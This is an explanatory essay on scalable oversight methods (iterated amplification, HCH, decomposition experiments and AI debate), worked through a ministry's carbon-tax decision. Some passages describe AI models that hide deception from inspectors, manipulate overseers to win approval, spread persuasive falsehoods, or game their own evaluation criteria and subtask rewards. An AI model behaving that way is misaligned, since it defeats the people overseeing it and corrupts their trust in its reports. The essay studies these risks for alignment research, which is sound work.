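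Iterated amplification closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, in which a search through possible moves improved on the network's first choice and the network then learned to predict the result of the search. But AlphaGo Zero could also learn from who won each game, while iterated amplification has no outside score. Its goal is defined only by how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies. This makes it usable for questions like carbon tax policy, which have no set of correct answers to check against, but it also means that no outside result will show when the process has gone wrong.

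Distillation can also reduce fidelity. Christiano and colleagues say the finished model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the person who split it up. They consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. But the model advising a ministry may then match the tree's answers without following its steps. If the model described its advice as the sum of ten estimates, the description could be false. The ministry could recover some of the steps by having an economist split the main question and put the parts to the finished model, but she still couldn't see the model's reasoning on each part.

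### What each step must preserve

Amplification has to make the system more capable without making it less trustworthy, and distillation has to pass both qualities on to the new model. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says it is an open question how to keep amplification from introducing misaligned behaviour.

It gives an example of how well-meaning helpers can go wrong. A company wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of assistants suggests aiming for more views, and a second group, which doesn't know why the company wants views, counts each one three times. A tree working on the carbon tax could make the same mistake if one copy asked another for the cheapest way to cut reported emissions, and the other suggested moving factories abroad.

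Individual copies will also make ordinary mistakes, so the FAQ proposes "reliability amplification", which means combining agents that are right perhaps 80% of the time into a group that is nearly always right. A simple way to do this is to have them vote. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But copies of one person tend to make the same errors, so if the economist discounts at 3% because that is the rate in her manual, all five copies of her will vote for 3%.

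Distillation can lose small details each time a new model imitates the previous team. The FAQ acknowledges that imitation alone would not be trustworthy after 100 rounds. It therefore adds a second kind of training, in which the previous team rewards the new model for good work and for answering detailed questions about its reasoning. Checking everything would take too much work, so the team audits at random and punishes deception heavily. The plan is for each round to produce a model that is stronger than the previous model but weaker than the team that audits it.

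Those audits depend on the model explaining its reasoning in terms the auditors can follow, which the FAQ calls a major unsolved problem. The argument for expecting honest explanations is that lies usually prove inconsistent under close questioning, as false accounts do in a tax audit. This is plausible for a lie about arithmetic but less so for a recommendation that rests on thousands of small interactions, where an invented explanation might be easier to defend than the real one.

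Hubinger considers a variant in which a person, helped by the previous version of the model, periodically inspects the new one. A model that had already become deceptive might hide its deception, so the inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it began. He adds that even an overseer stronger than the model could miss the deception, because hiding it may be easier than finding it.

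### Questions that a tree may never be able to answer

Even if each step preserved everything it should, repeated amplification might stop short of the answers people need. Christiano made this problem precise in 2016. He considered all the systems that a computer could run efficiently. System C is reachable from system A if a chain of systems leads from A to C and each one is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. An obstruction divides the systems into a lower and an upper group so that amplifying a member of the lower group never produces anything as good as a member of the upper group. If some system is unreachable, there must be an obstruction somewhere below it.

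In his simplest example, which is artificial, a woman's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of digits, and the only way to learn a string's value is to read her the string at one digit per second. If each copy of her lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, no team of copies, however large, can find the value for a string of 86,401 digits. This limit hardly matters for a random rule, since any other random digits would do as well, but it would matter a great deal if the rule held knowledge about how to predict the world.

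In another of Christiano's cases, the tree has to write a textbook on general relativity, but each person in it has only one day and has never learned calculus. No such person could learn the theory in a day, so the tree has to write the book without any single copy understanding it. The understanding would have to be spread across a huge number of people who somehow produce correct sentences. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem.

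Christiano later made a more hopeful guess about a similar feat, when a reader asked under his HCH post what a tree could do with ten levels in total, ten queries per person and one day per person. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion tasks, or three million years of continuous thought. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, if copies could also pass each other pointers, which are references to material too large to put in a message. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

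Learning people's values could also be an obstruction, because it may take longer than a day. Christiano wasn't sure this was a real obstruction, and didn't think it would be important even if it was. A system with only a basic understanding of people would still know that they don't want anything terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of it, and that they don't want it to fall behind its competitors. It could act on that and learn the rest later.

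This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, but it doesn't help much with a carbon tax. Knowing that the ministry wants to avoid disaster and stay in charge doesn't tell an adviser whether to discount at 2% or 3%. Suppose the ministry's economists would move from 3% to 2%, but only after a month of reading and arguing. If the change requires one person to spend a month on it, then in a tree where each copy works for a day, every copy will still favour 3%, and the tree's answer will be 3%. HCH would then have failed to capture what the economists would endorse on reflection. Giving each copy a month would help, but the model learns from examples provided by real people, and it is hard to collect many examples that each take a month.

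### Whether many short thoughts equal one long one

Copies might be able to split up the economists' month of reading if each could read one book and send notes to a colleague. It is unclear whether notes can replace the reading, which is one example of a general doubt about HCH. A comment on researcher Ajeya Cotra's post *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and points out that "Nobody in HCH thinks for a long time". The total thinking time can be enormous, but only if people can divide the thinking into pieces small enough to hand out.

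A person could clearly split some problems among copies of herself. Someone choosing where to buy a house could, given years, visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare safety, prices and things to do. Many copies of her could do the same in a few days, with some each checking one feature of one neighbourhood and others comparing the results. Much of the work on a carbon tax can be split in a similar way, such as estimating what each of 50 possible rates would do to each of 20 industries.

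Other thinking is harder to delegate. An economist who lives with a problem for months may come to see that she has been asking the wrong question, and it isn't obvious which one-day task would produce that insight. Hubinger says the method won't produce a competitive system if hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people can't replicate, but it should work if a person can always break a task she can't do into easier ones. He adds that this needs to be true only of the trained people who supply the data, not of everyone.

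Defenders of HCH have replied that it is enough if a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert, and that nobody needs to show HCH is equivalent to one person thinking for a long time. Christiano and colleagues argue from experience with organisations, which often do much better than individuals. They expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies have no office politics and can work one after another on tasks that can't run in parallel. The team also doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

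The comparison with organisations is encouraging but incomplete. A finance ministry can answer hard questions partly because it employs people who have spent 20 years on taxation and remember the last reform. A one-day tree has nobody like that. A trained model may make up for this, since it was trained on far more text about taxation than any official has read, but then the expertise comes from that training and not from the tree.

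### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that copies of a person can combine into something both smart and safe. He explained why in a long critique, published alongside Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky called the proposed tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that if a room can understand Chinese when the man inside doesn't, a tree can understand things that none of its members do. And people's good intentions only affect what they understand. In the carbon example, copies who each study one crop or one tariff might together produce the schedule that jumps in the eighth year. If that schedule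 seriously harmed some group, the copies might all be unable to see it.

He also doubted that such a tree would be very capable. He imagined a group of people who have only one day, in which they can get no further than algebra, and who must invent an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He couldn't see how they would manage it unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a program much smarter than themselves. Such a program, working to win their approval, might learn to manipulate them.

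Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming a system of well-meaning parts is always well-meaning. In his view, misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores best by some measure). His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case the method would have failed. He thought their real disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it by finding and testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

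This reply narrows the claim, but people still have to recognise harmful optimisation when they see it. A tree of copies that ranks thousands of tax schedules is searching for a high score. Whether that search is harmful depends on what the score leaves out, and perhaps no single copy knows what that is.

The two also discussed how exact the copies have to be. Yudkowsky liked exact imitation because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden extra ones. Ordinary training can't guarantee this. A trainer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but it is much harder to check that the program isn't also secretly sending phone signals. But Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming a person. It is easier to beat a great Go player of the past than to imitate his play so well that scholars can't tell the difference.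 An AI able to imitate people that closely would already be extremely powerful, and its builders would have to trust it before they could use it to build anything trustworthy.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He said he relied instead on a stronger overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning, and on techniques for finding the situations in which a model behaves badly. He said he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

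Language models have since shown that rough imitation of people's writing is possible long before superintelligence, which makes part of Yudkowsky's worry less pressing. But these imitations can differ from people in odd ways. GPT-4o was trained on a vast amount of human writing, yet it still wouldn't buy the flour for one cent over the limit. A tree of 11,111 copies of such a model would apply that same judgment at every level.

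Yudkowsky concluded that the approach wouldn't work unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence, although he admired the thinking behind it and wanted the work to continue. Christiano accepted the difficulties as legitimate but replied that rival approaches would face most of them too. Both agreed that a method a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. That limit comes from competition between AI developers. A ministry that sets a carbon tax once a decade could easily accept advice that costs ten times as much to produce.

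### Errors that sustain themselves or spread

The HCH equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the economist passes any difficult question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. A machine that always recommends $5 a ton then satisfies the equation, because it correctly predicts that she will say $5. So does a machine that always recommends $500. A reader of Christiano's post raised a more worrying possibility, an answer so manipulative that anyone who reads it passes it on. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the chain of questions never ends. He said that researchers would have to work to rule out the bad ones and shouldn't count on a training method to find the right one by luck.

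Stopping at a fixed depth removes the ambiguity, because every answer then rests on people who worked without help, but it doesn't remove the manipulation. An economist who would fall for only one argument in 10,000 may never meet it in her career, but a tree with 11,111 tasks could easily produce it, and the copy who receives it has the same weakness as the copy who wrote it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls it "security amplification" to reduce the set of questions that would make the whole group behave unpredictably or turn against its operator. This is harder than correcting random mistakes, because a majority vote doesn't protect against an argument that convinces everyone.

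The FAQ also accepts that if well-meaning assistants delegate to one another through 100 layers, the last one will probably have a badly distorted idea of what the operator wants. It proposes aiming for corrigibility, which here means that each assistant is very cautious about whether it is really helping and asks when it is unsure. Christiano expects this to be simpler to teach than a full set of values. He also expects it to reinforce itself, because a cautious assistant wants to become better at noticing its own mistakes. These are intuitions, and the FAQ says he would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if they were wrong.

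Caution wouldn't prevent every kind of bad influence. The FAQ concedes that an assistant could accidentally lead its operator to almost any conclusion, using only reasoning the operator approves of, if the operator's standards leave enough room. It treats this as no different from being misled by a brilliant human assistant, and says the programme doesn't aim to prevent it. This is a serious gap for policy advice. In advice on a discount rate, for example, one series of acceptable arguments can lead to 1.5% and another to 3%.

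### Tests of the method

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification in 2018 on five small computing problems. In one, the model is given a table of where a shuffle moves each of 64 items, and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 such shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles can be split into two questions about 20, first where the item is after 20 shuffles and then where 20 more take it. Repeated splitting leaves only questions about a single shuffle, which the system can answer from the table. The other problems included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points.

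A short program split the questions in place of a person, and the researchers compared iterated amplification with a model trained directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five problems, even though it was given correct answers only to the simplest look-up questions. It was at worst modestly slower to learn and needed about twice as much computing per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the splitting program, depending on the problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

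These results show that the loop can be stable without an outside score, which was not obvious in advance. But every problem had a definite right answer and an exact way to split it up, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up real questions. The training questions also covered the subquestions that would arise. The designers of a carbon adviser would have to anticipate thousands of subquestions, from wheat yields to bond prices.

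Christiano and colleagues could only sketch a more realistic case, in which a person compares two designs for a city's transit system. She asks which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong, and each question splits into further questions. One of these is how to trade off immediate costs against distant ones, which depends on the interest rate on debt, the return on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". A copy could look up or estimate the first two. The third is the moral part of the discount rate, and splitting the question isolates it but doesn't answer it. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn such value judgments from the way people combine the answers.

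Researchers have since kept the idea of splitting hard problems, often without trying to reproduce HCH. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* groups iterated amplification with recursive reward modelling, a related method. After GPT-4's release, Christiano wrote that methods based on splitting were a core part of the standard approach to alignment at all the main AI companies, and that his attempt to use them with GPT-3 had been premature. He also thought that neither amplification nor debate between AI systems was likely to keep working indefinitely as models improved without a major conceptual advance.

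*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as a way to produce a training signal. It contrasts this with the usual position of someone using a finished system, who has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer. A ministry is normally in the user's position. Amplification might have improved the AI adviser's training, but it doesn't establish whether a given memo is right.

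Amplification assumes that a person working with copies of a model can do better than the model alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results of AI-assisted evaluation so far "promising but mixed". One of its examples is CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of AI output to help people judge it. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI by itself. If that were true of every task, amplification would stop, because the team would have nothing to teach the model. But a person reading one critic's comments is a much simpler arrangement than a tree of thousands of tasks, so a better-organised team might still do better than the model alone.

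## Splitting a policy question into parts that people can check

A ministry can use decomposition, or splitting questions into subquestions, to check advice it already has. Iterated amplification uses decomposition to train models. An economist who can't judge a 400-page recommendation on carbon taxation may still be able to judge one page of it, as long as that page can be understood without the rest.

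### Five questions about a carbon tax

Suppose an AI adviser recommends taxing carbon at $60 a ton instead of $40. The ministry would like the higher rate, but only if it leaves a typical poor household no worse off and doesn't drive steel and cement makers abroad. It splits the recommendation into five parts and gives each to a different economist. (The figures in this example are illustrative.)

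| Part | Question | Can one person check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions response | How much would the country still emit at each rate? | Mostly, by looking at what happened when fuel prices rose in the past. But emissions also fall if factories leave. |
| Household cost | What would each rate add to a poor household's yearly bills? | Yes, from a household survey. |
| Trade effects | Would steel and cement makers move abroad? | Only if the checker knows how much compensation they would get. |
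| Use of revenue | How much could the government return to each household? | No. It depends on the remaining emissions and on what else the revenue has to pay for. |
| Enforcement | Could the tax office measure emissions and collect the tax? | Mostly, from the records of companies that sell fuel. |

How much weight to give harm in 2200 isn't on the list, because checking facts can't settle it.

The country has 10 million households. With a tax of $60 a ton, it would still emit 100 million tons a year, so the tax would raise $6 billion, enough to send every household $600. A typical poor household would pay $510 more in bills and come out $90 ahead. The economist who checks trade effects finds that the steel and cement makers would stay if the government gave them $1.5 billion a year. Each answer is right, and together they seem to support the $60 tax.

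But the household payments already use up all the revenue. After the manufacturers get their $1.5 billion, only $4.5 billion is left, or $450 per household, and the poor household loses $60 a year. At $40, the country would emit 110 million tons and the tax would raise $4.4 billion. The manufacturers would stay even without compensation, so each household could get $440. The poor household would pay $360 more in bills and come out $80 ahead. The ministry should therefore choose $40. None of the five economists could have found the mistake by checking one part, because it appears only when the parts are combined.

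The ministry could add a sixth question about whether any two parts use the same money. In general, though, someone has to check that all the answers are compatible, and that work grows quickly with the number of parts. Five parts make 10 pairs and 40 parts make 780, not counting problems that involve three parts at once. Decomposition works best when most pairs are obviously unrelated.

Language models also make mistakes when they combine answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Press and colleagues in which a model got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly.

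### How errors add up

The answers to the parts also have to be right. Suppose the full tree has 40 steps, each is right 98% of the time, the errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the recommendation. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. EleutherAI, a research group, saw a worse version of this in an early language model, which made more mistakes as problems gained more levels. The group suspected that the individual steps had also become too complex for the model.

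Majority voting helps here too. If three people answer each step independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

Each step is then right about 99.88% of the time, and all 40 are right about 95% of the time.

But voting can't remove errors that all three people share, just as it couldn't remove those shared by the economist's copies. If half of each person's errors are shared, each step is right just under 99% of the time, and the chance that all 40 are right is only about 66%. If every error were shared, that chance would fall back to 45%.

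Real policy questions are easier in one way, because many errors don't change the decision. If the poor household's extra bills came to $505 instead of $510, the ministry would still choose $40. But 98% is a high standard for a single step, and people in experiments have fallen well short of it.

### Experiments with people

Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, spent several years testing whether people can solve complex problems by splitting them into small tasks that make sense on their own, an approach it called factored cognition. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have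 needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four.

One puzzle passed through 41 people. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code still contained a mistake at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Researchers who study debate between AI systems have found a harder version of this problem, where an argument contains an error that nobody can feasibly locate. A participant later recalled that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

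This is weak evidence against decomposition. The players were new to the method, and only 25 of the puzzles reached more than five people. One of the organisers later said there wasn't much to conclude, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the result.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step, which is closer to a ministry's task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations, even when the claim was false. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At least four judges who had not read the review estimated how likely each step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if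 all of its steps passed.

With the most favourable settings, it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and performance depended heavily on them. When a step passed if its median estimate was above 75%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims. The results also didn't show whether two levels of argument worked better than one.

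The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Even for false claims, most of the average estimates were above 50%. A shared tendency to believe is a correlated error, so a majority vote does little to correct it. The favourable settings instead used almost the lowest estimate that any judge gave, which let one strong sceptic reject a step. This kept out nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. A ministry that gave each checker a veto would probably face the same trade-off.

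Ought also looked at why its method accepted false claims. Under a looser setting it accepted nine, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The evidence showed that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The economist who checks the household payments could make the same kind of mistake, since nothing on her page would mention the manufacturers.

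### Splitting questions for a language model

As Evans notes, Ought's experiments on arguments involved only people. Reppert and colleagues at Ought later applied decomposition to language models that answer questions about scientific papers. In their method, a developer starts with a simple split, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it, and tests it on papers with known answers. The developer looks through a record of every call to the model to find the step that failed, improves that step or splits it further, and repeats the process.

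This helped considerably. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98% on whether a medical trial had used a placebo, over 48 trials, and from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo, though over only 20 trials. It also rose from 53% to 70% on how well participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers in language processing. The models were much weaker than today's, which could probably answer many of these questions without such help.

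For the placebo task, Reppert and colleagues designed part of the split to copy their own reasoning, which was to list the groups in the trial and ask whether any of them looked like a placebo group. The record showed that this part contributed almost nothing. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking the model about every paragraph in turn and pooling the answers, and a simple keyword search did almost as well, at 94%. So people can follow and check a split even when they wouldn't approach the question that way themselves.

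Reppert and colleagues always had the right answers to test against. A ministry has none for the carbon tax as a whole, but it has some for the parts. For example, it could test the household step by comparing the model's estimates for past tax changes with what families later paid.

They also describe a 2021 OpenAI project in which Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. It learned from human examples and from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Reppert and colleagues say this approach made the summaries better and more coherent, and let people evaluate them. A person can judge the summary of one section without reading the book.

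Summarising in layers can lose information that turns out to matter. A detail that seems minor in the second chapter may explain the ending, and if the first summary leaves it out, no later step can recover it. The $1.5 billion could be lost in the same way if a summary of the trade analysis included only the point that manufacturers would stay.

### Models that split tasks for themselves

People designed the split in these earlier projects, but newer systems choose their own, mainly to gain capability, and nobody has to approve it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers get worse as the text gets longer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) deals with this by storing the text in a program outside the model, which gives the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches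 the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on as many of the pieces as it needs. The code collects the replies, and the model continues until it has an answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces. One task was to answer questions from 1,000 documents containing 6 to 11 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-5 couldn't process that much text and scored zero, while the recursive system answered 91% of the questions correctly. Another task required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58 as a recursive system. The recursive system cost an average of 33 cents a question, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5 alone. Its score rose to 76 when the calls could make further calls. A system that summarised the text whenever it grew too long scored only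 0.1, which supports the worry that summaries lose details.

Much of this gain came from searching rather than delegating. On the 1,000 documents, a version that could write code but couldn't call other models still scored 88%. Delegation mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every entry.

Choosing a good split was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hard problems, each made of connected subproblems. The table shows the percentage it solved by itself, as a recursive system that chose its own split, and as one with hints about how to split the problems.

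| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Own split | Split with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it chose how to split problems than when it didn't split them. With the hints, it improved in every subject. People may therefore still help by choosing the questions, even if a model answers them. But GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may need less help.

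These systems keep some fidelity because anyone can read the code and the calls, which makes the process easier to inspect than a single reply from a large model. If the code calculates the final answer from the replies, a reader can trace the answer back to them. But the model may write the final answer itself, in which case the record shows which pieces the system consulted but not whether the answer depended on them. The volume is also a problem, since comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 entries takes almost 500,000 comparisons. The language model's own reasoning in each call also remains hard to check. The design doesn't require steps that an economist would recognise, so the process would resemble the ministry's own method only by chance.

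Splitting a task can also improve a model's reasoning by hiding irrelevant information from it. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of model. The first reads the full record of its work before each step. The second starts each subproblem without that record and passes back only the answer. With enough data, the first matched the second on problems like those in training, but its accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer, while the second remained accurate. The full record had made shortcuts possible, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training.

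An adviser that copies a neighbouring country's carbon tax is taking the same kind of shortcut. If it had to estimate the damage from emissions without seeing any other country's rate, it would have nothing to copy. But Yang and colleagues' argument applies when the right answer to a subproblem depends only on its own description. This is roughly true of household bills but not of how to use the revenue, and the ministry spent $1.5 billion twice because the revenue question was treated in isolation.

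Some researchers now train a model to judge the parts as well. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), the model gives a subtask to a copy of itself and writes weighted criteria for success before the copy starts. It then scores the finished work against those criteria, and the score serves as a reward in training. A model could easily learn to write criteria that score its own work too highly. To prevent this, the researchers have it attempt the same subtask several times, use a program or an outside model to determine which attempts succeeded, and reward criteria that rank the successes above the failures.

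On a text game that requires coordination, the trained model succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier recursive method, and needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge. When the model scored its own work without being trained to write criteria, it had no advantage over the earlier method. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still learn to game its own evaluation, and they tested only one small model on two artificial benchmarks.

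The written criteria could be useful to a ministry, because an official could read and correct them before the work begins. She might add that payments to manufacturers and households must come out of the same budget. But the method doesn't require anyone to read the criteria, and it relies on tasks whose outcomes somebody can verify.

### Training a model to make checkable parts

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping human judgment involved when a powerful model, called the planner, divides a hard task into subtasks. A human-level AI solves each subtask and judges the solution, and its developers regularly retrain it on people's feedback so that it keeps up with changing values. The planner then combines the solutions, and a separate program checks whether the complete answer is correct. The planner's reward is the result of that check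 plus the sum of the subtask scores.

The proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that a planner rewarded for acceptable parts will also learn to combine them in acceptable ways. They illustrate the risk with an AI that has to book a restaurant for a group. It has three harmless abilities: asking someone for their preferences, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and booking a table. Using them in that order gets the group one reservation. But the AI could instead book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then look for one that suits everyone, which would create many unwanted reservations. A judge who looked at each ability separately would approve all three in both cases.

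Mai and colleagues suggest limiting the ways in which the planner can combine parts, and showing the judge a summary of the complete solution. They also want each subtask to be about as hard as a person can handle, because very simple subtasks push the difficult reasoning into the combining step. If a ministry split its carbon question into 400 trivial parts, it could check each part with great confidence, but nearly all the important reasoning would be in how the parts were combined. The preference for harder subtasks is in tension with the lesson of Ought's film experiment, where complicated steps led to many of the judges' mistakes and the researchers wanted smaller steps.

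Mai and colleagues argue that the method would make cheating harder, since every part has to pass a human-level judge. That should help against a bad part, but the ministry's mistake with the $1.5 billion would pass every such test. The reward also adds up the scores for the parts, so a planner might get a higher reward by creating many easy subtasks, unless the developers correct for the number of subtasks. For a question about a carbon tax, developers would also lack the program that checks the complete answer, so they would have to rely mostly on the scores for the parts.

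The paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments, but it suggests a way to test the hypothesis. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts of a task in a field where experts can then judge the complete solution. For tax policy, students could assess the parts of a rebate scheme before experienced officials assess the whole.

### Tacit expertise and the choice of questions

One objection to all of these methods is that much expertise is tacit, so experts can use it but can't put it into words. An official with 20 years in the tax office may sense that a rebate scheme will fail without being able to list her reasons, and a tree made of stated reasons would leave out her judgment. Ought ran into a similar problem with a review that conveyed that a film was good through a long description of its heroine's bad luck, although no single sentence of the description said much about the film's quality.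 Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to half of the cases in which Ought's method wrongly rejected a true claim. Christiano's example of people who must write a textbook on relativity without knowing calculus is an extreme form of the same problem.

The best reply is that a tree doesn't have to follow the expert's route, as long as some route reaches the answer through steps that people can check. The placebo task shows this on a small scale, since asking about every paragraph worked much better than copying how the researchers read a paper. The expert's judgment can also enter the tree as a single part. The ministry could show her descriptions of old rebate schemes without telling her how they turned out, and count how often she correctly predicts failure. It would then know how far to trust her without knowing how she reaches her predictions. This test needs many similar past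 cases, so it would work better for rebates than for abrupt changes in the climate.

A harder objection is that choosing the questions takes most of the expertise. The results in mathematics and computer science support this, since hints about how to split a problem turned a large loss into a gain. Zhang and colleagues also found that a system's first split had an important effect on its performance, even though the system often recovered from a bad one. If only someone who understands the whole problem can divide it well, decomposition won't help a ministry that lacks such a person.

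Defenders can answer that a good split may be easier to recognise than to invent. The ministry's five questions fit on half a page, and every economist there could read them. The ministry could also ask several advisers from different developers to split the same question, then look for items that appear on only one list. Models can learn to split better too. When Lyu and colleagues also rewarded their model for delegating substantial parts of tasks it went on to solve, its success on the hardest level of the text game rose from 5% to 23%, but its average on the other benchmark didn't improve.

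These replies are reasonable, but they depend on people noticing when a question is missing, and Ought's judges were bad at noticing missing evidence. The ministry's list, for example, has no question about whether the next government would repeal the tax. Its economists could answer all five questions correctly, make sure no money was spent twice, and still recommend a rate that would be repealed after an election.

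## Having AI systems argue before a judge who knows less

A ministry that splits a recommendation into parts still has to notice when a part is missing, and people are bad at that. In debate, a second AI system looks for what is missing. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each system earns its reward by winning, so it has a reason to find what its opponent got wrong or left out. For example, a system arguing against the $60 carbon tax could win by pointing out that the household payments and the manufacturers' compensation come from the same $6 billion.

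The proposal depends on the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly. Theorists have worked out conditions under which it holds, and experimenters have tested it on people and on AI judges.

### Following one disputed path

Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. In the version of debate that saves the judge the most work, they proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
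2. She splits her answer into smaller claims that would together establish it.
3. Bob picks the claim he thinks is false.
4. Alice splits that claim in the same way, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge checks it. Alice wins if it is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

Bob might dispute the poor household's extra bills, then the heating part of those bills, then the gas price used to calculate that part, until the only question left is whether the price came from this year's tariff or last year's. An official can look that up without understanding the rest of the argument.

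Suppose every claim splits in two and the argument has 20 levels of splits. There are then 2^20 claims at the bottom, or about a million. If each takes ten minutes to check, one person would need about 87 years to check them all. In a debate, the judge needs three and a half hours to check one of these claims and the 20 splits that lead down to it, making sure at each split that the two claims would establish the one above.

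If Alice's answer is false and her splits are sound, at least one of the two claims below it must be false, and the same applies to each false claim further down. So if Bob can tell which claim is false at each level, he can lead the judge to a false claim at the bottom. If Alice's answer is true and she splits it honestly, every claim below it is true, and Bob loses whichever path he picks.

### How far debate could stretch a judge

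Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved a result about the hardest questions debate can settle, restated in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). The result assumes that the judge can work only in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps she takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Working alone, she can solve only fairly easy problems. With one adviser, she can also settle problems that have a short proof, as when someone hands her the solution to a puzzle. With two debaters who argue perfectly, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

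Board games show why a second debater helps so much. White can force a win if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on until the game is won. With ten options at each of 20 turns, there are 10^20 possible games to check. But if two perfect players play each other, the judge only has to watch one game and see who wins.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who never makes a mistake, and a question with a definite answer. It also describes what happens when both debaters play perfectly, but doesn't show that training would teach them to do so.

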